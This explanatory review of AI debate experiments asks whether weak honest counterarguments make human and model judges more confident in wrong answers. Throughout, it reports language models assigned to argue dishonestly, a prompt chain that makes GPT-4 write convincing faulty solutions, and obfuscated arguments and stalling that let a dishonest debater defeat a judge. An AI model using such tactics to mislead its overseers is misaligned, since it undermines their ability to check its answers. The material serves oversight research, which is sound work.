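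Khan and colleagues note that when a consultant produces no evidence against its own answer, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent should quote any such evidence. If the honest debater overlooks it, the judge may assume none exists and trust the wrong answer more than she would have if a consultant had argued for it, but the experiment didn't test this.

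Difficult questions may also explain part of the pattern. In 26% of the lost debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

### Making the debaters weaker

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. They ran a tournament between 20 versions of several language models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and rated each version with the Elo system used in chess. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The chance that an honest debater beats a dishonest one is then

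P(honest debater wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400)),

where E_right is the honest debater's rating for right answers and E_wrong is the opponent's rating for wrong ones. If the two ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. If the honest debater's rating is 100 points lower, it wins only about 36% of the time.

Most debaters were better at defending right answers than wrong ones, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. As a result, when two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness lowered the judge's accuracy, because optimization helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

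A smaller experiment tested human judges on debates between two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. In 519 verdicts on 32 questions, judges were less accurate than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo. Both the right and wrong answers had less persuasive defenders, so the weaker honest arguments seem to have hurt accuracy more than the weaker dishonest arguments helped it. However, the questions were different from those in the main experiment, which may explain part of the drop.

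These results, like the errors in lost debates, support the claim that better honest arguments make judges more accurate, but they don't show that judges would have judged more accurately if they had heard nothing from the honest side.

None of the four papers tested human judges with weak, strong and missing counterarguments to the same case for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had most of what such a test needs: models of different strengths, transcripts that judges could read without taking part, and judges who reported their confidence. They also paired strong debaters with weaker ones, but only in the tournament, where a language model judged the debates and they used its verdicts to rate the debaters.

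## Human judges who start with an opinion: COVID-19, climate and new technologies

Judges often have an opinion about vaccines or climate change before a debate begins, and an honest debater may have to argue against it. Two studies recorded judges' answers and confidence before and after a debate, but only one allows a direct check for backfire. In that study, judges who kept a wrong answer after a debate became more confident in it, but only about half as much as judges who kept a wrong answer after a consultancy. This is evidence against backfire on average. Neither study measured the quality of the arguments, so the results don't rule out backfire when the honest debater argues badly.

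### True or false claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. She then discussed the claim over three rounds with one or two copies of the language model GPT-4o, asking questions as she went, and judged it again. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the table gives judges' accuracy before and after these discussions.

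| | All judges | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges to begin with. A judge's general view of the pandemic is a poor guide to whether she will get a particular claim right, since someone who trusts masks can still be wrong about cloth ones.

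The latest version of the study adds claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was evidently smaller.

Debate also improved calibration. Judges' average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. A judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, which is slightly worse than the average after debates and better than the average after consultancies. Judges in both procedures were still overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

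Debate's lead may come partly from how its judges were chosen. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful.

### What judges did after hearing one side or both

Some consultancy judges heard only the wrong side, so their results are a baseline for measuring backfire in debate. The next table sorts the COVID-19 sessions by what the judge heard and whether her first answer was right. The debate figures are calculated from the rates that Rahman and colleagues report.

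| What the judge heard | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case for the wrong answer | 19% of 90 | 51% of 140 |
| Both cases (debate) | 45% of 165 | 15% of 283 |
| Only the case for the right answer | 75% of 83 | 10% of 135 |

Adding an honest debater to oppose the wrong side made judges much more likely to correct a wrong answer and much less likely to abandon a right one. The choice of judges probably doesn't explain differences this large.

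Debate raised judges' accuracy by seven points on average, but some judges ended up worse off. Judges went from wrong to right in 74 debates and from right to wrong in 43, or about one debate in ten. The most likely cause of this harm is that the dishonest debater was persuasive, rather than that weak counterarguments backfired. When judges heard only the case for the wrong answer, half of those who began with the right answer changed their minds.

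The consultancies weakly suggest that arguments can push judges away from the answers they support. Judges abandoned the right answer in 14 of the 135 sessions where they began with it and heard only the case for it. They abandoned the wrong answer in 17 of the 90 sessions where they began with it and heard only the case for it, and 13 of those 17 sessions were with sceptics. Perhaps the consultant's case was so poor that it counted against the answer, as a disappointing stick did in the stick contest. But judges' questions may have exposed the problems with a false answer, and some people change their minds when asked a second time. A group that answered twice without hearing any arguments would have shown how often that happens.

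### Judges who stayed wrong

Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 9.9 points in debates and 20.0 points in consultancies, a statistically significant difference.

The rise of 9.9 points in these judges' confidence in the wrong answer may not be backfire, because they heard that answer defended as well as the right one. Consultancy suggests how much the case for the wrong answer could raise confidence on its own. Judging from the reported rates, about 48 of the mainstream consultancies ended with a judge who had been wrong throughout, and in 39 of those the judge had heard only the wrong side. The rise in confidence was about half as large in the debates, where judges also heard an honest debater, as in these consultancies.

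The two groups of judges aren't quite comparable. Of the mainstream judges who began wrong, 57% stayed wrong after a debate, compared with 91% after hearing only a consultant who agreed with them. Those who stayed wrong after a debate were probably more stubborn, because debate had already changed the minds of the more persuadable judges. That should make debate look worse in this comparison, but it still looks better. However, stubborn judges may have been more confident from the start, which would leave their confidence less room to rise.

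The average of 9.9 points could also include a minority of debates in which a weak argument backfired. For example, if confidence rose by 30 points in a fifth of the debates and by 5 points in the rest, the average would be 10. To find those debates, the researchers would have to know which honest arguments were weak.

### Supersonic aircraft and mirror life

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so earlier ones could not affect their answers. Judges first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the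 false one was that it had paid for research and then lost interest.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements for three rounds, using up to 100 words a turn. The dishonest debater had to argue as if the false general belief were true. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed to Concorde, and its opponent replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

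Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Sixteen people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks because the debate judges happened to start ten points lower, which gave them more room to improve, and the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be chance. Two of the other experiments also began with people reading a debate alone, before discussing it with others, and accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points at that stage. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Debate clearly helped, but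 ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen, and about 8% of judges changed to the wrong answer, compared with 4% in the main experiment alone.

Average confidence rose by 9.7 points after debate and 16.0 points after consultancy, much as it did with COVID-19 claims. But Carro and colleagues report confidence by judges' general beliefs, not by whether they stayed wrong. In the main debate experiment, 35 of the 92 judges stayed wrong. Their confidence would have risen by about 25 points on average if nobody else's had changed, but not at all if everyone else's had risen by 16 points. The published averages fit either case, so we can't tell whether these judges became surer of their mistake.

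High confidence was a fairly weak sign of accuracy. After debates, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time.

Another experiment tested whether the effects of a debate carry over to related questions. After the debate about the American ban, for instance, a judge might have to say whether a plane that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this experiment were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question they had read about. Their score was not significantly better than guessing, so the similarity is weak evidence for Carro and colleagues' view that the benefit transfers. The experiment also can't show whether a debate made anyone surer of a mistake, because judges answered different questions before and after it.

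### Voting and discussion

If weak counterarguments made mistaken judges unusually confident, giving confident judges more influence should make group decisions worse. Carro and colleagues have some data on this, collected for another purpose. They sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted.

Under simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence after the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct, both before and after the debate. It didn't lower accuracy, though, which is mild evidence against widespread backfire.

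When most members of a group began with the false general belief, the majority vote after the debate was right only 42% of the time. Individual judges in the three experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after a debate, and voting was not much better.

Some judges also discussed the debate with each other for up to ten minutes. After the discussion, their average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, but their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

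### Looking for objections and finding none

Judges who look for objections and find none may become more confident. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this in a study of 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability before and after reading an answer from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. The model was right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

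The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. They ended up right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted everything the model told them. Half of them also received research suggestions from the same model, but the suggestions didn't help.

Several participants explained why they had become more confident in a wrong answer. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. This is a poor inference, because someone who has spent 20 minutes reading about an unfamiliar medical condition might easily have missed the objection that a debater is supposed to find.

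Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's answer. The study can't show how much of the rise came from finding support and how much from failing to find objections.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers did supply the objections. In it, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model, and a randomly chosen half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments gave no clear advantage overall, but Recchia and colleagues report in the longer version of their paper that it improved accuracy on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than the one between Rahman's debates and consultancies, and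 the result also suggests that an opposing argument helps on average when the model is wrong. Like the other studies, the experiment didn't vary how good that argument was.

### Disagreement or weakness?

A judge may dismiss a counterargument because she disagrees with its conclusion or because its reasons are poor. She keeps her wrong answer in both cases, so her response alone doesn't show why she dismissed it. Looking at how the same argument affects someone who already favours the right answer helps distinguish the two.

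Suppose one judge is 80% confident in the wrong answer, another is 20% confident in it, and both read the same argument for the right answer. The table uses invented numbers to show their confidence in the wrong answer afterwards. The argument halves the odds of the wrong answer if the judges consider it fairly, but doubles them if it seems so weak that the judges conclude no better argument can exist.

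| How the judges respond | Judge who began at 80% | Judge who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the argument a fair hearing | 67% | 11% |
| The first dismisses it because she disagrees | 80% | 11% |
| Both take it as a sign that nothing better exists | 89% | 33% |

Disagreement would make only the first judge resist the argument, while weakness would also make the second judge less sure of the right answer. Disagreement could also raise the first judge's confidence, for instance if she thinks up objections while she reads, but it gives the second judge no reason to move toward the wrong answer.

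The debate studies offer some evidence about disagreement because they included people with opposing beliefs. Across the three experiments by Carro and colleagues in which people read a debate alone, 103 judges initially favored the wrong statement and held the false general belief behind it, and 33% of them switched to the right statement. Of the 64 who initially favored the wrong statement but held the true general belief, 38% switched. The difference was small, so a false general belief didn't make wrong answers much harder to correct.

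General beliefs seem to have mattered more for people who began with the right statement. Of the 40 who held the false general belief, 28% abandoned the right statement, compared with 12% of the 117 who held the true one. The false belief may have made the dishonest debater's case seem more plausible. Only 25 people changed to the wrong answer, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were more confident in a wrong answer were less likely to give it up. According to Rahman and colleagues, 62% of those with low initial confidence changed to the right answer, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. Even a perfectly fair judge needs more evidence to abandon a belief she holds with 90% confidence than one she holds with 60%, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show stubbornness.

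None of these results shows what happens when the argument itself is weak. Asking judges how good the argument was wouldn't settle this, because their beliefs affect their answers. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Deans-Browne and Singmann found that people's prior beliefs affected their judgments of how good everyday arguments were more than the arguments' quality did. Letting prior beliefs affect these judgments can be reasonable. For example, someone who is sure that supersonic airliners never existed has some reason to distrust a debater who brings up Concorde.

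Testing for backfire requires an experiment in which judges read a strong counterargument, a weak one or none. The same experiment could separate these two explanations if it included judges on both sides of the question and if people with no opinion rated the arguments first. If the weak argument moved judges on both sides toward the wrong answer, disagreement couldn't be the explanation.

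## When a debater cannot make a good case: assigned answers and errors no one can locate

Debate experiments produce many weak arguments for the wrong answer because they make models defend answers the models would reject. These arguments help the judge, but a weak argument for the right answer is dangerous. It can occur when the debaters themselves believe the wrong answer, although in the closest available experiment, an honest debater that would have picked the wrong answer still helped judges on average. A harder problem arises when the honest debater knows the other side's argument is false but can't find the mistake in it.

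### Self-defeating responses

A response is self-defeating when the debater admits or hints that the answer it is defending is wrong. In a small 2024 project, GPT-4 had to defend wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. By default, it gave self-defeating responses even when instructed to stick to the assigned answer, and this made the debates trivial.

The judge, GPT-3.5, was unreliable anyway. On questions it could answer correctly alone, it did worse after reading the debaters' responses. Changing "think about" to "think thoroughly through" in its instructions cut its correct verdicts from seven out of eight to two. Eight verdicts are too few to prove much, but a judge this sensitive to wording would be a poor choice for measuring how weak arguments change confidence.

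A chain of four prompts almost eliminated the self-defeating responses. GPT-4 first answered the question. It then listed mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, picked one, and wrote the faulty solution as a confident student would. The project didn't test whether these solutions fooled a judge.

Tests of backfire need something like this. If the debater defending the wrong answer reveals that it is wrong, the judge never becomes confident in it, and a weak counterargument can do little to make things worse. A model that has misjudged a question might also undermine its own case just as readily when defending the right answer.

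### Arguing with and against belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for answers they agree with. This study was separate from the group's later experiments with human judges. It began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. The researchers asked four models each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. A belief here means only a stable answer, and the researchers call their method relatively weak.

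The models debated each other in every pairing, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. All four had higher Elo ratings and won more consultancies when they defended what they believed.

The models persuaded the judge less often when they argued against their own beliefs, but those arguments tended to be better by other measures. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's belief, without being told which was which. It more often picked the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

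Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they aren't sure the same is true of AI. A simpler explanation for the difference in persuasiveness is that the judge often shared the debaters' beliefs from the start. When both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters kept changing. The debaters probably shared many of the judge's opinions, since few models would recommend taking the bribe. A debater arguing for its own belief would then usually be arguing for the judge's belief too, and could win without better arguments.

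Highly rated arguments aren't always persuasive, so a backfire experiment that uses ratings to choose its weak counterarguments should also check how much each one persuades people who have heard nothing else.

Debaters who can choose their answers don't always defend what they believe. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's presumed view. Without that description, models rarely abandoned their beliefs. If both debaters cater to a judge's mistaken opinion, nobody argues for the right answer.

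### The advantage of speaking second

Some of the debates were sequential, so the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and the second debater should have won about 145 of them if order made no difference. The second debater won far more than that in every pairing but one.

This could be because the second debater can answer an argument that the first can't defend, or because the judge favours whatever it read last. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for the second speaker. If the honest debater goes second half the time, the advantage helps the right answer about as often as the wrong one.

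An honest debater who speaks first may therefore seem weak only because she had no chance to answer the final attack. A test of backfire should vary the speaking order. Otherwise, researchers may blame her arguments for harm that the order caused.

### When the debaters believe the wrong answer

Most debates between models use two copies of the same model. If that model would get the question wrong on its own, the copy assigned the right answer has to argue against the answer it would have chosen, while its opponent defends that answer.

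Suppose a model's rating is 100 Elo points lower when it argues against its belief, and the truth gives no other advantage. The honest debater then wins 64% of debates when the model believes the right answer, but only 36% when it believes the wrong one. If the model believes the right answer on 90% of questions, honest debaters win about 61% of debates overall. The overall rate is above half even though honest debaters usually lose on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones where people most need debate to correct the model.

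The experiments by Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing this. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant and four models as judges, all now long out of date. Some questions were about a text that the judge couldn't see, as in the story experiments. Others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and for these the judge had the same information as the debaters.

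When the researchers assigned the answers, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every set of questions. The next table compares debate with the judge answering alone. It leaves out one set of questions with images, where debate made no clear difference.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
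| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The two results marked "worse" aren't evidence of backfire, because the judges who answered alone hadn't heard the case for the wrong answer either.

A more useful comparison looks only at answers the debater or consultant would have chosen itself. Kenton and colleagues made it by selecting, from the same debates and consultancies, those in which the model was defending the answer it gave when asked directly. In consultancy, judges were as easily convinced when this answer was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they accepted the wrong answer less often than in consultancy, but they also accepted the right answer slightly less often.

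In debates on questions the model got wrong, the honest debater was a copy of that model arguing for an answer it would not have given. Judges were still much more accurate than when they heard only a consultant defending the wrong answer. This is good evidence that an honest debater usually helps even when it would have answered differently.

In this comparison, consultants and debaters had the same limit of 150 words a turn, so the side arguing for the wrong answer had as much space in debate as in consultancy. The researchers also selected cases for both procedures by the same rule, so harder questions probably don't explain the difference. However, the consultancy judges could ask questions, all the judges were language models, and debate could still have backfired in some of the cases included in the averages.

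Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that involved no hidden text and that their strongest judge got wrong. Only three of these errors were due to poor arguing by the honest debater. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. In six of the other 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity. Weak arguments by the honest debater played a much larger part in the lost debates about stories, probably because the judges in those debates depended on the debaters for evidence.

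Another approach is to stop making debaters oppose answers they think are right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs the critic to confirm a solution if it is correct. This should prevent weak attacks on right answers. But a critic that overlooks an error will endorse the wrong answer, which could mislead a judge more than a weak objection would.

### Errors that nobody can find

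In the cases so far, a more capable or better informed debater could have made a stronger case for the right answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a situation in which even a very good debater may have little to say. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

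Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Standard tests show that it is the product of smaller primes, but there is no publicly known practical way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but not which one. If the honest debater could always tell, she could solve the unsolved problem of finding a factor by trying different values of X.

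With only two claims, she could guess. But a dishonest debater can keep splitting the argument into smaller pieces. Say she has to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false, and then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these two claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. She then defends each claim by splitting it in a similar way, using a new statement that nobody can settle. However often she does this, exactly one of the final steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

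| Rounds of splitting | Steps in the argument | Chance that a given step is false | Chance of finding the false step by checking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% (only two to check) |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 31% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1% |

After ten rounds, the honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere and that any particular step is 99.9% likely to be correct. If the judge examines one step, she will almost certainly find it correct.

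A judge should not simply distrust long arguments, because true arguments can be long too, and a dishonest debater can also say that they contain an error somewhere. In two of the honest physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the reasoning and already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Accepting the complaint that there must be an error somewhere lets dishonest debaters defeat long true arguments, but rejecting it lets long false arguments survive.

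Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would cause trouble, because the honest debater might be able to explain that factoring is much harder than checking her proof. In the physics debates, they saw no such obvious difference between the true arguments and the false ones. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may suspect an approach is wrong, but that suspicion is hard to justify to someone who hasn't.

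Errors are easier to find when an argument doesn't depend on every step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose a debater says that 66 of them do, when most don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. Checking five raises this to about three in four. But if she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false example can make her argument fail, and her opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

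### Why this is the hardest case

The students in the war experiments could have managed a shorter list, and with more careful reading, honest debaters in the story debates could have found many of the quotations they missed. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may have to check almost every step, even if she is as capable as her opponent. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debate then loses its intended advantage, which was that debaters would need to examine only a small part of a long argument.

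*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a different tactic, stalling, in which a dishonest debater makes plausible claims that take a long time to refute. The judge may run out of patience and go with her first impression. Unlike with obfuscation, the honest debater knows what is wrong with the claims and only needs more time to explain it.

The harm to the judge could go beyond a failure to correct her. As in the stick contest, what she infers from a weak case depends on what she expects of the person making it. Suppose the argument for the wrong answer has made her 70% confident in it, and she believes that a good opponent would find an error 80% of the time if there were one. When the honest debater fails to find one, the judge's confidence rises to

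0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%.

If she knew that the error was practically impossible to find, she would learn nothing from the failure and would stay at 70%. She would probably also stay at 70% in a consultancy, because she wouldn't see anyone look for the error and fail. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an honest debater could cause backfire even if no equally capable debater could have done better.

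Barnes and Christiano didn't compare judges' confidence with and without the honest debater's objections, so it is unknown whether judges respond this way. It is also unclear how much obfuscation adds in ordinary free-flowing debates, where dishonest debaters can use easier tactics, such as being ambiguous or changing the subject.

AI safety researchers still take the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the primary way debate could fail to match the results of a full examination of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that it arose naturally in the physics debates, and they designed a new form of debate to deal with it. The story experiments were unlikely to run into the problem because a single quotation can often settle a question about a 5,000-word story.

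## Language models as judges: coding problems, logic puzzles and trial evidence

Adding an opposing debater can make a language model judge much worse at rejecting wrong answers. In one experiment on programming tasks, the judge accepted 39% of wrong answers after a form of consultancy and 90% after debate. Faulty tests may explain part of this rise, and in the worst cases neither debater was arguing for the right verdict, so the result is not clear evidence of backfire. In later experiments by the same researchers, an opponent usually helped or made little difference. Model judges seem more inclined to follow bad criticism than to react against it.

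### Two confident debaters, both wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported debates in which the models chose their own answers. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a problem and defended it over two rounds. The judge, a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, could decide that both solutions were right, only one, or neither. Some problems were programming tasks, where automated tests determined which solutions were correct. Others were ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule behind a few example grids and applying it to a new one.

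The researchers compared debate with two simpler procedures. In one, each model defended its solution without responding to the other. In the other, the judge saw only the two solutions. On the programming tasks, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% after separate defences and 90% after a debate. The gap was concentrated in cases where both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge reached the right verdict 62% of the time after separate defences but only 11% after debate.

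Separate defences changed 4.6% of verdicts compared with showing the judge only the solutions, and debate changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes from debate were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge's credulity, since it concludes that one of the debaters must be right when both confidently answer each other's objections.

This differs from backfire caused by a weak counterargument because no debater defended the right verdict, which was "neither" when both solutions were wrong. Each debater argued for its own wrong solution, and the judge believed at least one of them. A stronger argument from either debater might have made things worse.

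Something like backfire could still have contributed. Any objection to a wrong solution supports the right verdict, even if the debater who raises it is also defending a wrong solution. If the objections were weak and easily answered, the judge may have seen that as evidence for the solution. But the researchers later dropped this format because the debaters had little incentive to engage with each other, so there may have been few objections. They also didn't measure how good the objections were.

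### Were the answers really wrong?

A few months later, Elasky and colleagues instead attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests or ambiguous instructions in many of the programming tasks. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original collection and found at least one problem in 646. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and the last. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test expected nine. Both debaters' solutions produced ten, the judge accepted both, and the test failed them. The experiment would have counted this as a mistake by the judge.

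Faulty tests alone can't explain why debate did so much worse than the other procedures, because the same tests graded the solutions in every procedure. Debate must have made the judge more willing to accept solutions that failed the tests. If those solutions were actually correct, debate was helping. Elasky and colleagues also suggest that a critic could exploit a faulty test by pointing out that the other side's code would fail it, but this should lower the false positive rate by making the judge reject more solutions.

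It is also unclear how many faults remained in the tasks the judge saw. Elasky and Nakasako say they had already cleaned these tasks once, and that this raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Repeating the debates on the fully corrected tasks would show how much of the 90% was due to faulty tasks. Until then, the figure is weak evidence that debate makes judges credulous.

### Choosing the best of four speeches

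The February study also tested whether better speeches help. In some debates and consultancies, the model wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that scored highest, while the solutions stayed the same. The clearest improvement came on the ARC-AGI puzzles in a simpler format, where one GPT-5-mini model proposed a solution and another criticized it. The table shows how often the judge's verdict was right.

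| | One version of each speech | Best of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

The judge did worse with a critic than without one when the speeches were ordinary, but better when the speeches were stronger. With the stronger speeches, the false positive rate fell by 14.7 points in debate and barely changed in consultancy.

This fits the idea that weak criticism does harm and strong criticism helps. However, the selection improved the proposer's speeches as well as the critic's, so the experiment can't show that better criticism caused the gain. This was also the only one of the study's 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy that debate won, and debate lost 11 of them. On the programming tasks, selecting speeches in this format helped consultancy about two points more than it helped debate.

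### A critic who is free to agree

In their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues used only the proposer-critic format, in which the critic reads the proposed solution and decides whether to agree with it. In consultancy, the proposer defends the solution alone. The researchers tested five pairs of models on either 976 programming-contest problems or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. In each pair, a stronger model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker one from the same company judged.

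The table shows the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted in each procedure and the share that the critic endorsed. The figures are estimates from the published error counts.

| Debater and judge | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 61% | 33% | 27% |
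| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 38% | 43% | 37% |

The critic greatly reduced the number of wrong solutions that judges accepted in the first three pairs, but made no clear difference in the other two. The small rise in the last row may be because the consultancies covered about 150 more problems than the debates.

A more direct test of backfire is to show the judge a wrong solution, either alone or with only the critic's first comment. Adding the comment made the larger Qwen judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, and the Gemini judge 20.5 points less likely. But the Claude judge became 8.5 points more likely to accept one, and the gpt-oss judge 4.5 points more likely.

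These two increases are probably not backfire from weak objections. In both pairs, the critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions, and an endorsement makes a solution look better. The increase for Claude is also only about four puzzles. A test for backfire would have to include only the wrong solutions that the critic opposed.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted about 32% of wrong solutions when it read only the critic's comment, and about 43% when it also read further speeches from both sides. It also accepted more right solutions, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Reading a defense of a solution against a critic may have made the solution seem more reliable, much as Elasky and Nakasako suggested in their first study. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the later speeches changed few verdicts.

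### Checking the critic's claims

Whether a critic helped seemed to depend partly on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. One proposer wrote a program to build a tree, a branching diagram, whose parts had to add up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that no tree could have. The larger Qwen judge had approved the program when there was no critic. This time it tried a case that neither debater had mentioned, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 when asked for 3, and rejected the program.

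In another case, the gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a correct objection. A program should have printed 1 when its input was 0, but it printed 4. The critic correctly identified the failure on this input but gave the program's output as 0. The judge cited a special rule in the code for an input of 0, though no such rule existed, and accepted the wrong program with 99% confidence.

This was either a failure to correct or backfire, depending on how confident the judge would have been without the critic.

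Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of the judges' explanations. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified Claude's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is large. It suggests that poor criticism could also hurt because the judge relies on the critic to have found any errors and stops looking for them itself. This is a little like Fernbach and colleagues' idea that weak evidence displaces better reasons people would have thought of themselves.

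### Do judges follow bad criticism?

In their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal separated cases where the critic was right about the solution from those where it was wrong. They reported the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies correctly.

| Debater and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
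| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
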